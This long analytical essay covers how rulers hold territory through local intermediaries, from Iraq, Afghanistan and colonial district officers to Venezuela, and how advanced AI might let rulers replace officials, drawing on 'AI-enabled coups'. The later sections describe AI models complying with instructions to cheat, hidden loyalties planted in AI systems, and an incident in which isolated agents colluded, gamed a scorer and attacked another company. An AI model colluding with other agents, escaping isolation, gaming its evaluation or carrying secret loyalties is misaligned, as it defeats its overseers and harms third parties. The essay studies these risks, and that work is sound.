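In reply, Downes matches countries that had a regime change with similar ones that didn't, and compares successful regime changes with failed attempts. The second comparison is useful because foreign powers had targeted the countries in both groups. But an attempt may fail because the government has a loyal army, and a loyal army also makes civil war less likely. That would make successful regime change look more harmful than it is.

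Other criticisms concern the choice of cases and control variables. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, thinks the definition used in a related study by Downes and Jonathan Monten, on whether regime change produces democracy, may leave out so many attempts that nobody can tell whether the results would hold in a wider sample. Ray argues that Downes should have been more selective about the factors he controlled for. If regime change causes civil war partly by breaking up the army, adjusting for the state of the army removes some of the effect he is trying to measure.

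Scholars also disagree about which kind of regime change is most dangerous. The political scientists Goran Peic and Dan Reiter concluded in 2011 that the risk of civil war rises when an intervener changes institutions as well as leaders, or when the change follows defeat in a war between states. They argued that both damage the state's infrastructural power. Downes finds that changing only the leader is more dangerous. In both accounts, however, the breakdown of the organisations that carried out the old ruler's orders plays a large part.

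The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011) reports that James Fearon, another political scientist, questioned whether American leaders were unaware of these risks. If they knew and went ahead, they may have wanted a hostile ruler gone more than they wanted a stable successor. That would change an assessment of their judgement, but not of what happens in the country afterwards.

### Iraq and the missing army

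American-led forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. By Machiavelli's reasoning, the country should have been easy to hold, because Saddam Hussein had governed through officials he appointed and dismissed at will, and by the end of the year American troops had killed his sons and captured him.

The occupation authority, under the American diplomat Paul Bremer, issued two orders that changed who worked for the state. The first, on 16 May, removed senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public employment. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, including many teachers who had joined the party for the sake of their careers. The second order, a week later, dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services, which put several hundred thousand soldiers out of work.

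Most of these people had been only intermediaries, but dismissal changed this for some of the officers. They still had military skills and comrades who trusted them, they knew where the weapons were, and they no longer had a salary to lose. The orders also gave officers all over the country the same grievance within a week. After protests, the occupation authority began paying stipends to former soldiers that summer, but by then they had learned that they could not rely on it for employment.

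Bremer defended the order by arguing that there was no army left to dissolve, because the conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. Downes and O'Rourke also say the army scattered instead of surrendering. Recalling it might have alienated the Kurds and Shia Arabs, whom its officers had helped Saddam repress. But the order certainly ended any prospect of calling some units back.

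Edelstein, writing a year into the occupation, worried about nearly the opposite problem, that the quick victory had left too much of the Ba'athist organisation intact and its loyalists still active. He thought an occupation goes better after a war so destructive that nobody expects the old regime to return.

In Japan, the Americans disbanded the army and barred some 200,000 people from public office, yet there was no insurgency. They had about as many soldiers relative to the population as the coalition had in Iraq, roughly six per thousand people. They began with 450,000 in a country of about 72 million, and the coalition had about 150,000 in a country of about 25 million. But in Japan the emperor had ordered the surrender, and the ministries kept working under ministers who passed on the occupiers' orders. In Iraq, the occupier dismissed the soldiers and the senior administrators together,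 while looters were emptying many of the ministries.

Clerics, tribal sheikhs and Kurdish parties filled much of the gap. Saddam had bullied or bribed the sheikhs and persecuted many of the clerics, but both groups had kept their own followers. Iraq had thus seemed as centralized as the sultan's kingdom, though it had many local leaders who resembled barons.

From 2007 the Americans paid to get some intermediaries back, hiring about 100,000 men, mostly Sunni Arabs and many of them former insurgents, to guard their own districts. The US special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction put the cost at about $370 million. Violence fell sharply, but the United States had sent extra troops at the same time, and the inspector general could not establish how much the programme had contributed. The Iraqi government had promised the men government jobs, but fewer than half received offers. When Islamic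 State attacked in 2014, the government had few supporters left in many of those districts.

The United States spent about $60 billion on Iraq's reconstruction, according to the inspector general's final review in 2013. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and far more Iraqis had died by then.

### Afghanistan from the capital down

With few troops of their own on the ground in Afghanistan, the Americans helped local commanders drive out the Taliban in late 2001, and these commanders took over much of the country. They were full local authorities, with soldiers, followers and often customs posts.

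The 2004 constitution then placed one of the world's more centralised governments over them. The president appointed the provincial governors, district governors and police chiefs. Voters elected provincial councils, but these could do little except advise. Administration was centralised on paper, but much of the force and revenue remained under local control.

The result was a long contest over appointments. Ismail Khan, who governed Herat in the west, kept much of the customs money from trade with Iran until President Hamid Karzai removed him in 2004 and made him a minister in Kabul. Atta Mohammad Noor ran the northern province of Balkh for over a decade and stayed in office for three months after President Ashraf Ghani dismissed him in December 2017.

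A strongman whom the president can dismiss at any time has good reason to invest in things the president can't take away, such as a militia or a private business. A governor with no local following depends instead on money and police from the capital. Neither has much reason to build provincial public institutions that would outlast his appointment.

The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak. By August 2021, it had spent $145 billion on rebuilding the country and another $837 billion on the war, according to the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction. The fighting had killed 2,443 American and 1,144 allied troops, at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police, and more than 48,000 Afghan civilians.

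The Taliban captured the first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and Kabul on 15 August. Some units fought hard, but many commanders and officials negotiated their surrender. The governor of Ghazni left under an arrangement with the Taliban, and the government then arrested him. A governor could hope for reinforcements if he expected his neighbours to hold out. If he expected them to surrender, he would get better terms by surrendering first, and more and more officials expected this after the Americans announced their departure.

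In its later reviews, the inspector general's office named centralisation as one long-standing contributor to the collapse, along with corruption and the government's weak legitimacy. It considered the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the most important single factor in the army's collapse. The Taliban also had a refuge in Pakistan, which no arrangement of provincial government could have closed.

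The strongmen did no better than the state that had sidelined them. Ismail Khan took up arms again in Herat, and the Taliban captured him. Noor fled to Uzbekistan. They might have been more useful if Kabul had not spent seventeen years trying to weaken them. The Taliban have since governed through appointed governors whom they move from province to province, much as the sultan did. These appointees had fought in the same movement for years and had reason to believe it would reward them, while few of Kabul's governors had reason to expect the same from the president.

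### The district officer

The economist Roger Myerson thinks both countries suffered from a method of state-building that outsiders adopted after 1945. In *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire*, he observes that foreign assistance now usually goes through a national government, which strengthens the capital against everyone else. British colonial rule in Africa relied instead on district officers, who each dealt directly with the leaders of a district of about 50,000 people.

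An officer spent at least two months a year touring his district, and if unrest broke out, his superiors would ask whether he had toured enough. He supervised the courts and local government, and chiefs had to deal with the empire through him. A provincial commissioner, usually a former district officer, oversaw three or four districts. Officers also took turns working in the colonial capital, so the people who made policy had recent experience carrying it out.

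Frederick Lugard, who governed Nigeria and wrote the standard treatise on the system, summed it up as decentralisation, continuity and cooperation. Each principle deals with a problem that the formal models identify:

- Decentralisation let the officer on the spot make a bargain without waiting for London.
- Continuity made the bargain last. An officer wrote down every promise to a local leader and left notes for his successor, so a chief didn't have to start again every few years. The change of officer also gave people a chance to complain about the previous one.
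- Cooperation meant giving local leaders a share. The village headman, the chief, a fund for local services and the colonial government each received a fixed portion of the tax.

At one officer per 50,000 people, Iraq would have needed about 500 officers in 2003. Even with several assistants each, their number would have been tiny next to the coalition's 150,000 troops. Emma Sky, a British adviser in Iraq, recalled General David Petraeus telling her that her work with Iraqi leaders had helped him understand how Britain ruled so much of the world with so few people. She was embarrassed by the comparison and told him it was a matter of relationships and trust.

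The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani is more critical of these relationships. He argues that the British turned chiefs into local despots who answered to the district officer and no longer to their communities. Myerson also cites research by Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer showing that areas of India the British had ruled through landlords still had lower farm productivity and higher infant mortality decades after independence.

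Myerson replies that despotism went against Lugard's own principle of cooperation, which should have led officers to set up inclusive councils. But he concedes that a despot may have seemed more reliable than a council to a government bent on domination. This concession makes it harder to separate the method from its abuses. The stability he admires came from the system as the British ran it, often through the kind of chiefs Mamdani describes, and nobody knows whether a version with councils would have been as cheap or as peaceful.

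The officers also worked in places where people remembered how much force the empire could use. In 1906 Lugard's forces put down an uprising at Satiru, in northern Nigeria, and killed around 2,000 villagers. Myerson acknowledges that Britain repressed revolts by force, and his claim of a half-century of peace leaves out colonies with European settlers, such as Kenya. A low annual cost after such a conquest is weak evidence of what the same number of officials could achieve without one.

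Attitudes to foreign rule have changed as well. Edelstein expects any long occupation to provoke nationalism, and Myerson accepts that the record of colonial promises makes people suspicious of outsiders who say they have come to help. Iraq's history suggests that the change came early. Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and sent political officers, many with experience of India, to the districts. In 1920 a revolt spread across much of the country, and Britain needed a large army to suppress it. Britain then installed Faisal as king and relied partly on bombing from the air to keep order. Edelstein lists this occupation as a failure, although it took place when the system of district officers was near its height in Africa.

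### Venezuela since January 2026

In January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but left his government in place. According to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), its structure survived, and Maduro's former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, has cooperated closely with Washington since replacing him.

This avoids what happened in Iraq, because the officers and officials kept their posts. It also differs from the American invasion of Panama in 1989. The Loop's *Regime change in Venezuela* recounts that Panama's new president took his oath on an American base while bombs were still falling. In Venezuela the opposition had a strong claim to office. Downes and O'Rourke report that its candidate won more than twice as many votes as Maduro in 2024, but that Maduro kept the loyalty of about a third of the population,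 including those who ran the security forces. An opposition government would have had to win those people over or replace them.

In *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*, Tarre (2026) traces American influence over Rodríguez to the threat of another attack and to control of Venezuela's oil, the country's main source of income. Control of the oil is more unusual, because most patrons have to send money to a dependent government, while Washington can withhold money that Venezuela earns.

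Rodríguez is under acute pressure to satisfy both Washington and the commanders and party leaders she inherited from Maduro, any of whom might decide that she has conceded too much. *Venezuela for the Venezuelans* describes her publicly rejecting the idea that foreigners run the country while her government waits for Washington to release oil revenue and frozen assets.

Downes and O'Rourke wrote before the raid and did not consider that American forces might seize Maduro and leave everyone else in office. They doubted that threats or air strikes would remove him and expected trouble afterwards if he fell. Removing him proved much easier than they had suggested, but nine months is too short a time to judge their prediction of trouble afterwards, especially since so much of the old regime remains. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has set out three phases: stabilisation, recovery and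 transition. Elections belong to the third, so Rodríguez and the officials around her have a strong incentive to prolong the first two.

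## How AI could change the cost of holding control

American forces removed Venezuela's president in a night, but Washington still needed his officials to run the country. Conquerors have nearly always needed such help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let rulers do without it.

The argument starts from how rule works today. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, civil servants to carry out his orders and workers to produce the wealth he taxes, and any of these people can refuse. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon had to resign within a year.

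The next two steps are forecasts. The first is that AI systems and robots will become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers. The second is that the head of a government, army or company will obtain systems loyal to him alone. A ruler with such a workforce would no longer have to win anyone's cooperation.

Most of the report is about seizing power, but its argument applies at least as well to holding it. A strike has little force against a ruler whose AI systems can do the strikers' work. Machiavelli warned that a conqueror can neither satisfy the people who helped him win nor treat them harshly, and the Spanish Crown spent decades dealing with its own conquistadors. A ruler with an AI workforce could replace such helpers and might never have to reward them.

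*AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, makes forecasts about AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. These systems would be better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design, public administration and persuasion. The paper does not expect them to obey one person by default, since governments and the public will want them to follow the law. But leaders may push hard for obedience, especially in a crisis, and orders and laws can conflict. In one scenario, a country that fears war buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they would carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

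### Seeing what agents do

In the formal models' example, unrest followed effort 20 percent of the time and neglect 50 percent of the time. A governor who could save 1 by neglecting his work would therefore neglect it unless he feared a future loss of at least 3.7.

Suppose the ruler now has AI systems that read the governor's accounts, track police patrols and compare complaints from every village. They report him as negligent in 2 percent of the periods when he works and 90 percent of the periods when he doesn't. The condition for effort becomes

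0.9 × 0.88 × (loss of future value after a bad report) ≥ 1

so a loss of about 1.3 is enough. A ruler who punishes every bad report will punish an honest governor one period in fifty, instead of one in five.

The AI systems help the ruler work out who is at fault for unrest, but unrest still follows honest work as often as before. As in the original example, he does even better if he threatens a larger loss and forgives most bad reports. The table compares his best policy under each kind of evidence, with the other numbers unchanged.

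| | Ruler sees only unrest | Ruler has AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss that makes the governor work | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Share of bad signals that trigger an intervention | 18% | 5% |
| Average time before an intervention | 28 periods | about 1,070 periods |
| Agency cost per period | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Good monitoring therefore makes ruling through local authorities more attractive, raising what the ruler saves compared with direct control from 1.5 to almost 2 per period. A ruler whose AI can monitor his governors but can't do their jobs should keep them.

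The error rates in this example are invented, and they don't account for the governor's attempts to fool the monitor. If the systems measure his effort partly by counting patrols, he can send the same patrol up and down the main road. Suppose he learns to hide neglect so well that it leads to a bad report only 30 percent of the time. A ruler who relied only on the reports would then need to threaten a loss of 4, slightly more than before he had AI. *AI-enabled coups* notes that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to deceive, which would help a governor who controls most of the information they receive.

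Cheap AI labour could also let governments use legal powers that they often leave unused for lack of staff. With enough AI clerks, a tax office could look for mistakes in every return that a troublesome governor and his relatives had ever filed, and overlook the same mistakes in a loyal governor's returns.

### Doing without them

*AI-enabled coups* estimates that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. The estimate divides a forecast of the company's computing power, 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of a human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. It assumes AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as a brain does. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. For physical work, the paper cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to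 run, which could fall below $1 after factories scale up production, though the robots can't yet match people at every task.

Even the lowest of these figures would amount to an enormous civil service. At the British colonial ratio of one district officer to 50,000 people, a country of 340 million would have 6,800 officers. A million AI copies would provide one officer for every 340 residents.

But conquerors have used local authorities for their standing with residents as well as their labour. The armed groups in eastern Congo had chiefs campaign for them because villagers accepted the chiefs and not the groups. An AI system could learn what every household earns, but it would lack a chief's family ties and the favours households owe him. The ruler would have to rely on force or hope that AI persuasion could make up for this lack, and that it could is another forecast.

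The formal example gives a rough test of when a ruler would gain by replacing a governor with AI administrators. Unrest broke out in 40 percent of periods under direct control and in 20 percent with a hard-working governor. If AI administrators reduced the 40 percent to 30, the ruler would still be better off with the governor. If they reduced it to 20 or less at no extra expense, he would have no reason to keep the governor. As AI improves, governors' jobs could therefore become safer for some years and then disappear.

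Holding control may also get little easier for the ruler until AI can do almost everything. Suppose running a province involves ten tasks and AI systems can do nine. The people who do the tenth, perhaps the engineers who repair the power lines, can still bring the province to a halt. They may find it easier to agree on a strike than the whole civil service did, because there are fewer of them. A ruler who dismissed everyone else too early would also repeat the mistake of the American orders in Iraq.

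### Paying for loyalty

In Myerson's model, a governor who could steal a budget of 100 needs a rent of 10 a year to stay honest. If AI auditors can block nine thefts out of ten before the money leaves the country, the governor can expect to gain only 10 from trying to steal it, so a rent of 1 a year is enough.

The prospect of replacement has the opposite effect. If the governor sees a one-in-five chance each year that an AI system will take over his job, the future of the post is worth much less to him. To keep him honest, the ruler would have to pay him 28 a year instead of 10 if there are no auditors, or 2.8 if auditors block nine thefts in ten. A ruler who talks openly about automating the civil service before he has good auditors will therefore have to pay officials more or accept less loyalty from them.

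A ruler with fully loyal AI systems would not have to offer them rents or promises. He could therefore do without the court of senior supporters that Myerson describes, which makes a ruler's promises believable only because it could overthrow him.

AI could also change where governments get their revenue. *AI-enabled coups* compares a government that taxes AI companies with one that relies on oil revenue. Governments of resource-rich countries often become less accountable because they depend less on what their citizens earn. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive, since such people pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel, but that automation could remove much of this reason. In Myerson's model of the remote town, the ruler's fear of losing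 tax revenue was the residents' only leverage.

A large income from AI could also make it believable that the ruler would outbid any challenger, as foreign aid does in the example of two exploited groups.

### Fifty revolts at once

In the example of fifty provinces that share the same bad years, the ruler could put down four revolts a year and lost control about once in 20 years. If robot soldiers let him put down 17 a year, he would lose control about once in 3,000 years, even if the provinces revolted as often as before. But the robots would have to keep working in the bad years, when a war or a power shortage might disable them.

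AI could also affect what local authorities believe about one another. According to *AI-enabled coups*, coups often succeed because they look inevitable. In one of its scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support in the armed forces, and nobody in the army seriously opposes the coup.

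A ruler could use a shared AI adviser to discourage local authorities from resisting together, by making each of them modestly more doubtful about the others. In the earlier example, eight authorities could succeed only if they all resisted. After a clear breach of the rules, each put the chance that any one of the others would also see grounds for resistance at 95 percent, which made the chance that all seven would do so 70 percent. Suppose all eight consult an adviser that the ruler controls, and it lowers their estimate for each of the others to 75 percent. The chance that all seven will join then falls to 13 percent, which is below the one-in-six chance needed to make resistance worthwhile, so all eight submit.

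Governors who know that the ruler controls their adviser would presumably stop trusting it. But they may not know, and even if they did, they would still need another way to find out what their neighbours think.

### When the ruler dies

Changes of ruler are dangerous partly because governors don't know whether the new ruler will honour the old one's promises. AI systems could reduce this danger by keeping a record of every bargain, like the handover notes of British district officers, and by continuing to pay every pension without a break when a ruler dies.

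A harder problem is whom the systems should obey after the ruler dies. If they obey a named heir, the heir has a reason to hasten the ruler's death, but if they obey whoever holds the office, anyone who seizes the office also controls the systems.

The ruler could instead leave written instructions for the systems to follow, but these would be unclear in some cases. *AI-enabled coups* discusses the same problem for systems that follow the law, and finds a danger in each way of handling it. If the systems infer what the law's writer intended, the writer gains great power, perhaps to pursue aims that nobody else can see in the text. If they defer to a committee's interpretation, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the text themselves, they may act on a loophole that no one foresaw. Once dead, the ruler could not correct a misreading, and a committee that decided what he would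 have wanted would soon rule in his place.

### Could a regime last forever?

The strongest claim about holding control is in *AI-enabled coups*, which says that AI could let coup leaders stay in power indefinitely. It cites *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 paper by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that AI as capable as people would make it technically feasible to "lock in" a set of values or institutions by building systems that preserve them.

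Past regimes have ended because rulers died, heirs wanted something different, officials served themselves or rebelled, or foreigners invaded. Software doesn't age, and engineers can store its instructions in many places and compare the copies, so that errors don't build up as they do when each generation teaches the next. AI officials could train their successors to pursue the same goals. If all this worked, foreigners would be the main danger left. The report therefore concludes that a ruler with complete global dominance could lock in his control, but that outsiders could prevent a ruler of only one state from doing so, unless treaties against interference also became permanent.

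Small risks add up over such long periods. A regime with a constant 0.5 percent chance of ending each year has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07 percent. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.00007 percent. Lower agency costs would not be enough to achieve this, because the ruler's systems would also have to survive natural disasters, design faults and dangers that their builders had not foreseen.

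Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In his post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names the claim about stability as one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later set out the argument more fully, but it still concerns what would be feasible with technology that doesn't exist yet.

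A much weaker version is easier to believe and would still matter. Most states in the historical data ended within a few centuries. A regime that used AI to survive three or four changes of ruler without a serious revolt would be unusual, and it would not need perfect software to do so.

### The loyalty of the machines

All these savings depend on the AI systems' doing what the ruler wants, but like any other intermediaries, they might not.

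The AI systems' loyalty could fail in two ways. The developers might have tried to make the systems loyal and failed without noticing. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a coup with such systems might succeed only until the systems took power themselves. Or somebody might have deliberately given them a hidden loyalty. According to the report, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, because he could have AI systems do the work without telling any human employee. The first disloyal systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, and so on until some of them were running an army.

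In 2025 it was still very difficult to give an AI model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Though Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one, they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

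A ruler would have the same difficulty as those auditors. To check his AI workforce, he needs engineers he trusts who understand it, so he has to reward and watch them, as rulers have always had to do with their guards. If he replaces the engineers with AI systems, he has no independent way to check the workforce.

Disloyal AI systems could also all turn on the ruler at the same time. In the earlier example, fifty human governors who revolted independently overwhelmed him only about once in 7,000 years. Suppose he replaces them with fifty copies of one AI system, and a hidden fault gives the system a 1 percent chance each year of turning against him. Because the copies share the fault, they would all turn together, and he would lose control about once in 100 years.

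Using several different AI systems would help a ruler only if he could defeat all the copies of any one system. Suppose five systems each run ten provinces. A ruler who can put down only four revolts would lose control whenever any one system failed, about once in 20 years. If he could put down ten, he would lose control only when two systems failed in the same year, about once in 1,000 years. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers for much the same reason. But the ruler would then have to deal with several suppliers, each of which controls something he can't do without.

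### What if the governors have AI too?

The savings also depend on the ruler having better AI than the people he rules. According to 80,000 Hours, he might not have this advantage if many companies produce equally good systems, laggards catch up with the leader, or competition keeps cheap and capable AI available to everyone. *AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing access to strategic advice widely, so that no small group gets an overwhelming advantage.

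Local authorities could use AI to hide their revenue, check the ruler's claims and organise. For example, governors could each give a secret pledge to an AI system they all trusted, which would reveal and activate the pledges only when enough governors had signed. No governor would then have to go first and face the whole army alone.

The ruler would try to infiltrate such a system or ban it. He would probably also have far more computing power than any governor, and a better version of the same AI. Whether access to AI would be wide enough to offset these advantages depends on markets and laws as much as on technology.

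Wide access to AI could also separate local authorities from their followers. Hamilton and Madison counted on people's trust in their state governments. A governor with robot guards and AI tax collectors would need less of that trust. He might be harder for the ruler to intimidate, but if the ruler did defeat him, few people would mind. The society would still have many barons, but like the sultan's officials, they would leave no loyal followers behind when defeated.

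### One throne to capture

In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, argues more generally against concentrating power. He tells a story about a wise king whose neighbours' subjects keep joining his kingdom. Each newcomer makes it stronger against foreign armies but not against enemies at court. A rival noble poisons the king, beheads his own political enemies in the dead king's name and rules the enlarged kingdom harshly. Habryka thinks a patchwork of city-states might achieve much less, but it would not all fall at once and would tempt usurpers less.

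He writes about movements and organisations, including those he helped to build, and doesn't discuss AI rulers. He doesn't rule out centralising power, but says that anyone who plans to do so should first work out how to defend it against corruption and enemies. His argument applies especially strongly to an AI workforce that takes orders from one person. A noble who poisons a king must still win over the guards, governors and tax collectors, but someone who steals the authority to command AI systems doing those jobs gains control of them all at once.

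In the comments, a reader objects that divided groups are usually easier to co-opt. The Spanish conquerors exploited quarrels among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian Empire paid Greek cities to fight one another. Habryka replies that a loose movement, which follows whoever has the most prestige, is both poorly coordinated and easy to capture. He thinks many alternatives would be easier to defend, including some with more coordination, such as formal membership and courts. On this view, having rules that a usurper can't simply ignore matters more than the number of centres.

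A ruler who relies on AI could adopt such rules. *AI-enabled coups* proposes several for democracies, such as requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, or letting a court veto unlawful orders. Autonomous weapons could also have an off-switch that humans control. These measures would make stolen authority harder to use, but they would also let other people block the ruler's own orders. To protect himself from capture, he would have to create a group much like Myerson's court, even though AI appealed to him because it would let him rule without one.

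### A developer or a state

An AI developer and a state would face these costs from opposite starting points. The comparison below covers today's developers and a typical large state, before either has built anything new.

| | AI developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | None | Army and police |
| Revenue | Customers and investors, under contracts that courts enforce | Taxes |
| Knowledge of the population | What users reveal | Tax, property and police records |
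| Best AI systems | Has them first | Buys them or takes them over |
| Electricity and chips | Depends on the grid and on other companies | Can control the grid, but may import chips |

A developer's position is weaker than its technology suggests. It relies on the courts to protect its ownership of its computers and models, and a large data centre can't move and needs as much electricity as a city. An alarmed government could arrest the directors or cut off the power without using any AI. The developer is also small compared with a country. 80,000 Hours observes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, while no company earns as much as 1 percent.

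*AI-enabled coups* includes a scenario in which a developer overcomes all this. The company automates its own research and then most other work, earns and raises trillions of dollars, and fills new factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, uses them to neutralise key officials, and declares himself acting head of state. Every step is a forecast, and the government would have to let the company build the factories. Afterwards the executive would still have to administer a whole country, with drones patrolling the capital but no courts or tax offices loyal to him.

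80,000 Hours describes a less violent route, in a scenario it calls very stylised. The American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. A fictional company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and he drops the idea. The executives eventually become powerful enough to take over openly but see no need to.

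Apex rules indirectly through the American state. The company can use the state's courts, police and tax system without building its own, and officials keep obeying a government they regard as legitimate. But the president still commands an army, and Apex's control depends on nobody finding out how its advisers choose their advice.

By contrast, a state that wants to tighten its hold already has local authorities, records and people's habits of obedience, so even AI that only monitors officials would be useful to it immediately. Such monitoring requires much less than replacing the whole civil service and is forecast to come sooner. A developer with the same technology but no officials to monitor could only sell it. But the state has to get its AI from somewhere, and a developer that supplies the systems for its police, army and tax offices may become the intermediary it depends on most.

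A head of state could try to solve this by moving AI development into a single government project. *AI-enabled coups* warns that such a project would make the state and its army depend on one supplier for all their AI systems, so any secret loyalty or security flaw would affect all of those systems. It would also leave no rival company with the skill to inspect the project's work. The head of state would have removed the independent developers, but the people running the project would know more about his AI workforce than he did.

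Capturing one government would not give either actor control of the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so the path from one successful power grab to controlling the world might be long. In the meantime, other states could shelter the ruler's opponents, copy his technology or withhold the chips his systems run on.

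## What has been observed with AI so far

Nobody has yet observed an AI developer, or a state with advanced AI, keeping control of a society it has newly come to dominate. No ruler has replaced a civil service or an army with AI systems. The evidence addresses separate parts of the argument that a loyal AI workforce would let a ruler do without local authorities: whether AI systems obey, whether a ruler can rely on them, whether they help him see what people are doing, and whether existing authorities can obstruct him.

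### Orders that people refuse

The best evidence on obedience comes from games played for small sums. In the first experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans each watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while the others had to let a computer program report for them. The way they instructed the program made a large difference to how honest the reports were.

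| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial is closest to how a ruler would probably use AI administrators. A president who tells a tax system to raise as much revenue as possible has not ordered anyone to forge an assessment, even if the system then forges some. By contrast, Nixon had to name the man he wanted dismissed, so his officials knew exactly what they were refusing to do.

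Köbis and colleagues then compared human agents with AI models. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out, with a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, also received instructions. In a second game, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 percent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. Nearly all the agents, human and machine, followed honest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives these rates for instructions to cheat as much as possible:

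| Game | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models behaved similarly in the dice game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

These results support the claim that AI systems would carry out some orders that people refuse. How much this would help a ruler depends on how many people must carry out an order. Suppose he wants ten tax clerks to falsify their parts of a rival's accounts, and the plan fails if any of them refuses. If each clerk complies 42 percent of the time, all ten will comply about once in 6,000 attempts. At 93 percent, all ten will comply almost half the time. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer to the same order, so the ruler would get all ten or none more often than if each clerk decided independently.

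Human refusal protects much less against an order that any one official can carry out. A ruler who asks three officials in turn, each with a 42 percent chance of agreeing, has an 80 percent chance of finding one who will. Nixon found a willing official on his third attempt, but the publicity from the first two refusals hurt him.

The models in these games also cheated for whoever gave the instructions, so their obedience was not loyalty. They would presumably have helped a governor hide his province's taxes from the ruler as readily as they would have helped the ruler. Köbis and colleagues also tested short warnings against cheating. In the dice game, GPT-4 became mostly honest after any of them. The other three models kept cheating most of the time unless the warning flatly prohibited misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions. Anyone who could add such a sentence, perhaps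 a developer or a court, could have stopped most of the cheating.

However, the stakes were tiny, and refusing to lie about dice is very different from refusing to fire on a crowd. The agents also could not collude with one another. Developers have since replaced all four models with much more capable ones, so the exact rates don't describe the systems a ruler could use now.

### Agents that found one another

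A ruler's agents also have to do what he wants when nobody is giving them step-by-step orders. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data, though nobody had told them to.

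The agents formed a kind of organisation, in which some looked for weaknesses and others coordinated. One agent that was running out of computing budget passed its work to a successor with a larger budget, which assigned jobs to the rest. OpenAI had kept the agents apart, much as the East India Company's treaties kept Indian princes apart, but the agents' separation failed.

The agents don't seem to have wanted power. METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, investigated the episode together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Most of them already had an answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it.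 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in did not improve any agent's score.

This is a new form of moral hazard. The governor in the earlier example sent one patrol up and down the main road because the ruler was counting patrols. These agents pursued a score so persistently that they broke into another company's computers, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 93 percent of the tasks they discussed. If a ruler gave such agents a target that honest work could not reach, such as no unrest at all in a province that hates him, he might get similar behavior.

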